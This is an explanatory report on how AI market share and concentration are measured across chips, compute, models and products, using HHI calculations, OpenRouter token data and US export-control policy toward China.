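# AI Market Share and Concentration in Chips, Models and Products: Which Kinds Matter and Why

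## What market share means in AI and why governments care about it

Market share is one participant's portion of a stated total, such as all the sales of a product in a year. In artificial intelligence (AI), the participant may be a company or a country, and the total may be chips sold, computing power installed, text processed, users, revenue or profit. A country can lead by one of these measures and trail by another. The choice of measure matters to policy because American officials have, since 2025, described AI competition with China as a contest for market share.

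In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said of the AI race with China that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he meant a share of the whole technology, from chips through models to applications, and that he wanted most of the world to use the American version. David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, had said in a speech on 10 June 2025, reported by MeriTalk, that the United States would have won if in five years American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute", meaning the computing power of AI chips. Five weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025), he spoke instead of American companies having 80 percent of the market, and did not mention compute.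 The United States would have lost if Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment, had that 80 percent.

### The official argument

Sacks and Krishnan argued that wide adoption of a country's AI lets it set standards, which bring wealth and security. Sacks said that technology companies win by diffusion, and he wanted American technology to become the standard. The White House's policy site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, also states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Sacks expected AI to have a major effect on the economy and the military, and he warned that losing in AI would shift the global balance of power against the United States.

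The US government was then allowing Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to sell some older products in China. Krishnan also argued that these sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he added that the exported chips were few in number and far weaker than the best American ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagreed at the same Axios event. He said that even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models, and that better Chinese models reduce the United States' market share further up the chain.

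Their disagreement comes partly from which total they choose. In his June speech, Sacks also wanted the United States to have the most compute, by a large margin over China. A chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company raises the American share of global compute if compute is counted by whose technology it is, but narrows the gap with China if it is counted by who runs it. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200 chips and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

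By late 2026 the official wording had changed, but the aim remained the same. The Commerce Department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI. In November its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which declared a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, within the limits of national security. The announcement does not use the words "market share", but they still appear in the dispute around it. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, mentioned critics who want the government to put national security ahead of market share.

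The main instrument is an export programme under Executive Order 14320, which directs the Commerce Department to promote packages of American AI technology abroad. According to the International Trade Administration's call for proposals, the aims are to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. Industry groups submitted 78 applications. In November 2026 the department selected 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Members get help with marketing, financing and export licences, but no contract. Months earlier, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had urged the government to run the programme as economic statecraft and to stop approving deals that companies would make anyway. If they are right that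 the government approves such deals, a rise in American exports would be weak evidence that the programme had an effect.

Governments of countries that import AI worry about dependence, and many are drawing up "sovereign AI" strategies. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, points out that they face a trade-off between the resilience that national capacity brings and the cost of duplicating expensive infrastructure. American officials have tried to address the worry about dependence. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told Ratna in *Trump's science and tech man lays out White House's global AI strategy* that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and he advised countries against aiming for full self-sufficiency. *US wants India to build on American AI stack*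 (Goreja, 2026) reports that Krishnan made a similar offer to India in February 2026, under which Indian companies would supply local languages and local data centres on top of an American base.

### One request and the layers beneath it

Suppose a tenant in Doha pastes a lease into a chat app and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. A Qatari start-up makes the app, and its name is the only one the tenant sees. The app sends the text to a data centre in Qatar that an American cloud company owns and runs. The servers there contain accelerators (chips for AI calculations) that Nvidia designed in California. TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch company ASML, with memory from SK Hynix in Korea. The answer comes from a version of Qwen, a model that the start-up downloaded from the Chinese company Alibaba and installed on the rented servers.

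This report divides the AI supply chain, or AI stack, into materials and machines, chips, data centres and cloud, models, and products. Other accounts divide it differently. Frost and colleagues distinguish compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The US Commerce Department requires its consortia to cover AI hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications for particular industries, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report on the programme. Both lists include a separate layer for data, and the department's also includes one for security.

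ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix work mostly in one layer, supplying inputs for computing power. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent and others are vertically integrated, meaning they operate across most or all of the layers. Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify the business descriptions in American companies' annual filings, and found that the listed American AI giants worked in about two layers each in the early 2000s and three to four by 2020–24. That count leaves out what a company builds only for itself. Chip sales figures also miss the accelerators that Google designs and installs in its own data centres, though these add to the world's compute.

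Two distinctions at the model layer affect every count of use. The first is between training and inference. In training, a developer runs large numbers of chips, often for weeks, to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the finished model, as when it reads the tenant's lease. Both use chips, but only inference answers customers' requests, so a country could have a small share of the world's requests and still have enough compute to train a leading model. American export rules reflect this difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to keep companies from China and certain other countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres, but it exempts the recommender systems of shops and social media.

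The other distinction is between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Qwen and run it on their own or rented machines. Alibaba receives no payment from the Doha start-up, does not see the tenant's question, and cannot switch the model off. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer runs or licenses, so the developer or its licensee can meter each request, charge for it, change the model or refuse the customer.

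### Six shares

The Doha request adds something to six different totals, and the credit goes to different holders.

| Share of | What goes into the total | Who gets the credit in the Doha example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Accelerators sold in a period, in units or dollars | Nvidia |
| Installed compute | Computing power of all chips now running | The American cloud company, as owner |
| Tokens | Text that models process | Alibaba, as the model's developer |
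| Users | People who use a product in a period | The Qatari start-up |
| Revenue | Customers' payments within a layer | The start-up, the cloud company and Nvidia, each in its own layer |
| Profit | Revenue less costs | Any of the three, depending on prices and costs |

A supplier's share of chip sales (a flow) can differ from its share of installed compute (a stock). A supplier that dominates this year's sales may have made a smaller share of the chips now in use, because older chips from other makers are still running. Unit counts are also misleading when chips differ in performance, so a measure of compute has to weight each chip by its performance.

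Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers count and bill for. Krishnan suggested them as a possible measure of market share, and Axios noted that they would be hard to count, especially for Chinese technology. One reason is that several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without their usage being recorded centrally. Models also split text differently and write different amounts before answering, so equal token counts don't necessarily mean equal amounts of useful work.

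A company's market share can vary widely depending on whether one counts users, tokens or revenue. Suppose a free chat app has 90 million users who each use 1,000 tokens a day, and a coding tool has 10 million subscribers who each use 30,000. The chat app has 90 percent of the users and 23 percent of the tokens (90 billion of 390 billion), but earns no revenue from them. The coding tool's maker earns all the revenue, but may still lose money if its computing bill exceeds its subscription income. Adding up revenue across every layer also counts some money more than once, because the rent the start-up pays the cloud company helps to pay for Nvidia's chips.

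### Countries, firms and market power

A country's share depends on how nationality is assigned. In November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the Qatari national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). If all of them arrive, the United States has 300,000 chips when counted by seller, 200,000 by operator and none by location. Sacks's target of 80 percent is based on the count by seller. The export-control bureau's rule of the same month is based on where the companies that use the chips have their headquarters, wherever the data centre is.

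A national share also combines the sales of firms that may be rivals. An American share of 80 percent could belong to one company or to forty that undercut each other, and a foreign customer would be in a very different position in each case. The US government does not own these companies, so it can turn their sales into leverage only through law, for instance by refusing export licences, or by persuading them to cooperate.

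Market power is a supplier's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so is unprofitable. A large market share can be a sign of it. But if customers can switch easily, or new rivals may be about to enter, a large supplier has to behave much like a small one. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of concentration, has the same limit because it is calculated only from market shares. A supplier can also lose share for reasons unrelated to price. In September 2025, for example, Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. A company can also have market power with only a small share of AI spending. ASML accounts for a small part of that spending, but no other company sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

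Frost and colleagues describe the AI giants as fierce competitors who can nonetheless set the terms on which others get critical inputs. They cite research in which young, innovative industries go through intense competition, after which many firms leave and the industry becomes more concentrated. Current rivalry is therefore a poor guide to how much choice customers will have later.

Governments care who holds these shares for four reasons. The first is security, because a state or company could use its hold on chips and computing power to strengthen itself or to deny them to others. Sales and installed compute are the most relevant measures of that hold. The second is the values and safety of the models, since a widely used model might spread its maker's outlook, and the number of developers might affect how carefully they work. Tokens and users are closer measures here, and in Doha they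 count towards a Chinese developer's share even though the chips and the data centre are American. The third is control of the consumer product, because whoever owns the app or device can choose which model its users reach. The fourth is profit, which may collect in a different layer from the one with the most users. Only part of it reaches a country's citizens, through wages, taxes and shareholdings.

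## How concentrated each layer is, and how the unit changes the answer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. A market with a single firm has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, the maximum. A market with a hundred firms at 1 percent each has an HHI of 100. Because the shares are squared, a firm with 40 percent of a market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 percent.

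Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent, squared and added, give an HHI of 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. The market is therefore as concentrated as one with about 2.4 equal-sized firms (10,000 / 4,174). The number is below three because the largest supplier is much larger than the other two.

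### From models to minerals

Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, used figures available in July to put most layers of the AI stack on the HHI scale in an August 2026 preprint (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Akimitsu reports the same figure of 4,174 for this memory.

| Step | Who is counted | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
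| Model use | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Firms | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
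| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging is the step that joins logic and memory into a working accelerator, and gallium is a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest in models and cloud, which regilators have examined most closely, and severe in the layers that supply them. American competition agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and only models and cloud fall below that. The preprint gives no HHI for electricity, which is limited by a wait of about five years to connect a new power plant to the American grid. No company's market share measures that wait.

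The figures vary in quality. The gallium shares come from the US Geological Survey, and the memory and packaging shares come from market-research firms. For cloud, Akimitsu uses revenue shares as a stand-in for installed compute. The figure for models comes from one website's traffic.

Akimitsu squares only the shares of participants that a source names and leaves out the rest, as if it belonged to many tiny suppliers. Each index is therefore a minimum. Packaging's index of 8,100 is 90². If a single rival held the other 10 percent, the index would be 8,200, so the choice makes little difference when the leader is that large.

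For minerals, the stage of production matters more. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79 percent of it. Graphite's concentration score is 1,833 for reserves in the ground, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Akimitsu found the same order for every mineral with reported reserves and refining figures, and infers that the concentration comes from countries' investment in refineries, not from geology.

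### Firms or countries

Akimitsu's table measures concentration by firm from models to lithography but by country for minerals, so part of the rise from top to bottom comes from the change of unit. The shares in the preprint are enough to calculate country figures for several of the upper layers. The three leading cloud companies are all American, and their combined 63 percent share gives an index of at least 3,969 by country, compared with 1,410 by firm. SK Hynix and Samsung are both Korean, so the index for memory rises from 4,174 by firm to about 6,700 by country. Packaging and lithography barely change because one firm dominates each.

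The choice of unit changes the result most for models. Akimitsu cites a concentration index of about 490 by developer, based on the number of frontier models each organisation released, and about 5,539 by the developer's country. But the 490 is for 2025, and the 5,539 is for the first seven months of 2026, when the sample contained only 23 models. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, so the comparison for 2025 is between 490 and a little over 4,000. Measured by country, concentration still increases towards the physical inputs, but it is already high in models and cloud.

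Counting by firm instead of by country would lower the mineral figures. If ten Chinese refiners of equal size shared China's 90 percent of rare-earth processing, the index by firm would be about 810, less than the figure for model use. The right unit depends on who can act as one supplier. Ten competing refiners could not easily agree to raise their prices, but one government can require all of them to hold an export licence. China imposed that requirement for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States the following year. The American and Chinese governments can also restrict exports by their cloud and model companies, though neither normally sets those companies' prices.

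### The traffic behind the model figure

Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models from different companies. On 20 July 2026, the largest model developer had 19 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, and no other reached 16 percent. OpenRouter publishes these rankings every week, which is why so many claims about AI market share are based on its data.

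OpenRouter's rankings leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who use consumer chat apps. Large companies mostly reach models through the big cloud platforms, according to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital. OpenRouter's customers are more often start-ups and people trying things out. OpenRouter also does not host models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), which account for 95 percent of the tokens at Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others.

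Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter carries 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI tokens, but does not show how it calculated this. Other figures in the same report suggest that even 5 percent may have been too high at the time. Fireworks claims 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume, and Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion in 30 days, nearly as much as OpenRouter handled for all its customers.

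Spending also suggests that OpenRouter handles a small portion of the market. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates the company's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter takes a fee of 5 to 5.5 percent, so its customers were spending roughly $2.5 to $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had reached $30 billion by the end of March, according to Activant Capital.

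OpenRouter's share may have grown since. Fortune (2026) put its traffic at more than 20 trillion tokens a week in August, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put it at 210 trillion for the week to 22 November. Either the platform's traffic grew about tenfold in three months or the August figure was already out of date. Either way, the estimate of 5 to 10 percent describes mid-2026 at best.

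The rankings also change quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had only 20 percent of the tokens four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. The number of developers with models on offer rose from 43 to 85. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so its customers probably switch more often than companies that have built one developer's model into their own systems.

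### The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter

CNBC obtained OpenRouter figures for American companies alone, which Quartz (2026) relays. These companies sent 4.5 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30 percent every week from 8 February 2026 and had reached as high as 46 percent by early July. Fortune reports a record 58 percent by mid-July. OpenRouter's data specialist, Justin Summerville, pointed to price, saying that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones.

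Fortune reports that American models' share of tokens among all OpenRouter customers fell from roughly 70 percent to about 30 percent in the year to August 2026, while Chinese models' share rose above 60 percent. Akimitsu's figures for July are similar, at 66 percent for Chinese models and 33 percent for American ones. The squares of those two shares add up to 5,445, so OpenRouter's traffic is as concentrated by country as the count of new models is.

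Later reports give lower Chinese shares, but these are probably minimums, so they do not show a decline from the summer. Yicai Global gives Chinese models 111 of 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, in the week to 22 November. For 5 to 11 October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives them 86.74 of 172 trillion, or 50 percent, and American models 18.97 trillion. It assigns the remaining 66 trillion to no country. The five leading Chinese models account for almost 82 of the 86.74 trillion, so the national totals probably cover only the models at the top of the ranking.

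The choice of total also exaggerated an early estimate of Chinese models' share. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) claimed in its headline that Chinese models had taken 61 percent of the global market in February. That was their share of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten most popular models, 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion. They had 44 percent of all 12.1 trillion tokens on the platform that week. Global Times, citing CNBC, gives a much lower 6 to 13 percent for February. The two sources may describe different weeks, because the leading Chinese model of late February, MiniMax's M2.5, came out only on the 13th.

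AI Central's *The Undercut* went further, claiming that Chinese models had captured nearly half of American enterprise AI traffic. That claim is based on their 46 percent share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the peak week. If OpenRouter carried a tenth of American companies' tokens, those Chinese-model tokens would be under 5 percent of the total, and the Chinese share of the other nine-tenths would be unknown.

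Spending data give a very different impression from the token counts. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. In July 2026, 6.1 percent of its customers that bought AI paid for a platform offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated purchases. Both sets of figures can be right, because Ramp counts each business once however much it uses, while a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens.

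### The model layer by revenue and by users

A developer's share of tokens can differ from its share of revenue, even within OpenRouter. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a third-party analysis by Vantage, estimates that on 27 November OpenAI had 4.9 percent of the tokens but the highest billings, at $6.66 million a day, or about $4 per million tokens. Chinese developers can have heavy traffic but little revenue. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Z.ai, whose model ranked second on OpenRouter in October, had revenue of about $107 million in 2025.

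A full calculation by revenue needs figures that developers do not publish on a common basis. As an illustration, if OpenAI's revenue matched Anthropic's $30 billion and many small developers shared another $15 billion, the two leaders would have 40 percent each and the HHI would be 3,200, about the same as for three equal-sized firms. The exact amounts matter less than the leaders' combined share. Two equal firms with a combined 60 percent of revenue bring the index to at least 1,800 however small their rivals are, and an unequal split raises it further.

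Consumer users are harder still to count. Companies report their own user totals, some weekly and some monthly, and a person who uses two chat apps counts in both apps' totals. Downloads are a poor substitute. Kimi, the app of the Chinese developer Moonshot, had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after a new model came out in July 2026, but that figure does not measure how many people kept using it. If three apps had 60, 20 and 10 percent of users and the rest were scattered across many small apps, the HHI would be about 4,100. Any app with more than about 42 percent of users would push the index past 1,800 on its own.

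The same layer can therefore appear wide open or highly concentrated:

| What is counted in the model layer | Period | HHI | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | Database count, cited by Akimitsu |
| OpenRouter tokens, by company running the model | November 2026 | about 600 | Calculated from Vantage's estimates |
| OpenRouter tokens, by developer | July 2026 | about 1,150 | Akimitsu's calculation |
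| Revenue, by developer | 2026 | 3,200 | Illustration; Anthropic's figure reported, the rest assumed |
| Consumer users, by app | None | 4,100 | Illustration; all shares assumed |
| New models, by country | 2025 | at least 4,040 | Calculated from Akimitsu's counts |
| OpenRouter tokens, by country | July 2026 | about 5,450 | Calculated from Akimitsu's shares |

The concentration index is low when measured by the company running the model, because dozens of firms sell access to the same open-weight models. For example, a DeepSeek model is often available from several hosts that DeepSeek doesn't control. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 providers, including such hosts, on OpenRouter in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year. More than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

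### Why Nvidia has 86 percent in one count and two thirds in another

Akimitsu states that Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The source of this number is unclear, because the text cites a report from 2021 while a note to the table describes it as an analyst estimate for 2025. The preprint also does not specify whether it is a share of units, revenue or computing power. Data from the research group Epoch AI put Nvidia's share at about two thirds.

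Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, includes chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, many of which are missing from ordinary sales figures. Suppose Nvidia sells 86 of every 100 units of computing power on the open market. If cloud companies install another 29 units of their own design, Nvidia's share falls from 86% to two thirds (86 of 129), even though it has sold just as many chips.

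Epoch AI also measures computing power rather than money. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's share of the same set of chips would be larger if measured in money, because customers pay Nvidia a price that includes its profit, while Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers to make it.

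The estimates are rough, with most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because Nvidia discloses more, and the Amazon figures are the least reliable. The totals cover all chips sold since the records begin, including any that owners have since retired. Epoch AI expects this to matter little, since recent sales make up most of the stock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the total when the database came out in January 2026.

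Chip design is still highly concentrated at the lower share. Correcting the leading firm's share from 86 percent to two thirds lowers the minimum HHI from 7,396 to 4,444, which is equivalent to going from little more than one equal-sized firm to about two.

Ownership of the chips is more dispersed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It ranks Google first because of its TPUs. If the five had equal shares, they would add about 1,000 to the HHI. But all five are American, so the HHI calculated by owners' country is at least 5,041.

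### What concentration can show about market power

Three 2019 articles in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which Akimitsu summarises, explain why a high HHI does not prove market power. Carl Shapiro argued that a national or industry-wide figure may not correspond to any set of products that customers choose between. Even in a well-defined market, concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from worse ones, so the reason for the rise matters. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against inferring market power directly from concentration, an older method that economists have largely abandoned, and called for studies of particular industries. Chad Syverson stressed that the conclusion depends on how one defines and measures market power. The main alternative to concentration figures is to estimate from company accounts how far prices exceed costs,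 but this requires strong assumptions of its own.

Changing a market's boundaries can even reverse the trend in measured concentration. Akimitsu cites research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. A chain that opens shops across the country can raise national concentration while giving each town another place to buy.

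Akimitsu replies that each layer in the preprint is a single step that AI companies cannot work around, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. This is convincing for lithography, though the HHI adds nothing to the fact that ASML has no rival. It is less convincing for accelerators, where Google has built a substitute for its own use and a few very large buyers may be able to bargain. Akimitsu accepts that a powerful buyer can keep a dominant supplier from raising prices.

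A low concentration index for models can hide power over particular customers. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took tokens mainly from earlier Sonnets and hardly affected other developers' models. Programmers used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. An index covering all model use combines these uses into one market, though a cheap translation model may not be a substitute for a programmer's coding model. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the study used only one model, and most of those that used several gave over 90 percent of their tokens to one. Firms may rely on one model because switching is costly or only because they prefer it, and market shares cannot distinguish the two explanations.

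## Why a share of compute differs from a share of model use

Compute is what economists call a rival good, because one person's use leaves less for others. A model's parameters are non-rival, since they are a file that many people can copy. If a bank in Seoul keeps an accelerator busy all afternoon, nobody else can use it until the bank has finished, but if the bank downloads Qwen, everyone else can still download it. A country that buys half of this year's chips therefore leaves the rest of the world with the other half. A developer whose model handles half of this year's tokens has taken customers from other developers, but their models still work and customers can go back to them.

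### Chips and models compared

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or trained models. Large collections of chips are easy to find, their owners can keep others from using them, anyone can measure their computing power, and very few companies can make them.

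A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the size Amazon's cloud division had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The data centre that houses it also needs permits and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. They accept that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding it would not reveal which models run there.

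Whoever holds a chip can refuse a customer or disconnect the machine. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control, because people who have downloaded the model can keep copying it even if the original website removes it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

A closed model is easier to withhold, but rivals may reproduce some of its abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes a Chinese campaign of this kind in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and links it to China's growing shortage of compute.

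Every answer a model gives uses scarce chip time. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates from around 2020 that put inference, the running of models, at 60 to 90 percent of AI computing work. The developer of a closed model has to find the chips to serve its customers, but other companies and users can find the chips to run an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore win a large share of use while owning little compute.

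The American export rule of November 2026 shows that a government can measure compute precisely. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Token counts offer no comparable unit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule removed an earlier control on exports of model parameters. The government had never enforced the regulation containing that control, so its removal is not evidence that such a control fails.

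Chips also stay useful for years. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022, and David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute analysis that Huawei's latest chip still lags it. The H200 belongs to the same generation. A source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said that by the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Scarcity explains the increase, but buyers would not pay that much for an obsolete machine.

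Customers can switch models far more quickly than a country can build up its share of compute. The AI-assistant start-up Lindy AI cut its inference costs by 90 percent when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Chinese models at 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. Nobody has a full count of the world's workloads, so the exact levels are doubtful, but OpenRouter's traffic moved in the same direction. A country could hardly raise its share of installed compute from 1 to 30 percent in a year, because it would need to obtain nearly a third of the world's chips.

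| | AI chip | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can several users have it at once? | Only by dividing its capacity | Yes, each with a full copy | Yes, if the developer has enough chips |
| Can its supplier withhold it? | Yes, before delivery; afterwards the holder controls it | Not after publication | Yes, though rivals may imitate it |
| How long does it stay in use? | Years | Often months at the top of the rankings; old copies still run | Until customers leave or the developer withdraws it |
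| Can outsiders count it? | Fairly well, from sales, power use and chip performance | Poorly, because people run it privately | Only from the developer's or a reseller's figures |

A country has to keep adding chips to hold its share of the world's compute, even if its existing chips last for years. If the world's compute doubles in a year, chips that made up 10 percent of it at the start make up 5 percent at the end.

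### Sales share and installed share

Suppose country A makes 90 of the world's 100 chips and country B makes the other 10, and at first each keeps its own. B then buys 30 chips from A. A's share of chip sales, counted by who made the chips, is still 90 percent. But A now runs 60 chips and B runs 40, so A's lead in installed chips has fallen from 80 to 20.

| | A's share of sales | A's installed share | B's installed share |
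|---|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps its own chips | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| B buys 30 of A's 90 chips | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| A makes 30 extra chips and sells them to B | 92% | 69% | 31% |

If A can make extra chips for B, A gives up none of its own compute. A's share of sales rises to 120 of 130, but its share of installed compute falls because B has more chips than before. Every row of the table would meet Sacks's target of 80 percent, which is based on whose technology is used.

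Members of Congress have wanted the United States to have a large share of both compute and model use. In December 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require the government to refuse export licences for chips more powerful than those it already allowed, for at least 30 months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) quotes two of the bill's supporters. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, attributed the American lead to dominance of the world's computing power and wanted to deny Beijing the chips. Chris Coons, a Democrat, wanted the best models built in the United States and the world's infrastructure built on American technology. Ricketts's argument is about who has the compute, while Coons's goal for the world's infrastructure requires exports.

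Sales records can also misstate where chips are. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

Even an accurate map of where chips are would not show who uses them. At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He also said that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

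### The argument for selling

Nvidia and its supporters argue that selling chips to China helps the United States even though the sales raise China's share of installed compute. Their argument depends on Chinese buyers coming to rely on American software, Chinese chipmakers losing revenue and scale, and the United States keeping some influence over the buyers.

The claim about software rests mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Code written for CUDA needs more work to run well on a Huawei chip. As more engineers learn CUDA and publish tools for it, new developers have more reason to choose Nvidia. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports Huang's argument that sales will make China dependent on American technology, while bans will force Chinese rivals to innovate.

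Krishnan's point about Huawei's lost revenue matters because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million. With fewer sales, Huawei has less money for its next design and less experience making chips in volume. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and says that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition makes them stronger abroad. In December 2025 he added that weakened chips would not help, because Chinese customers would refuse them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

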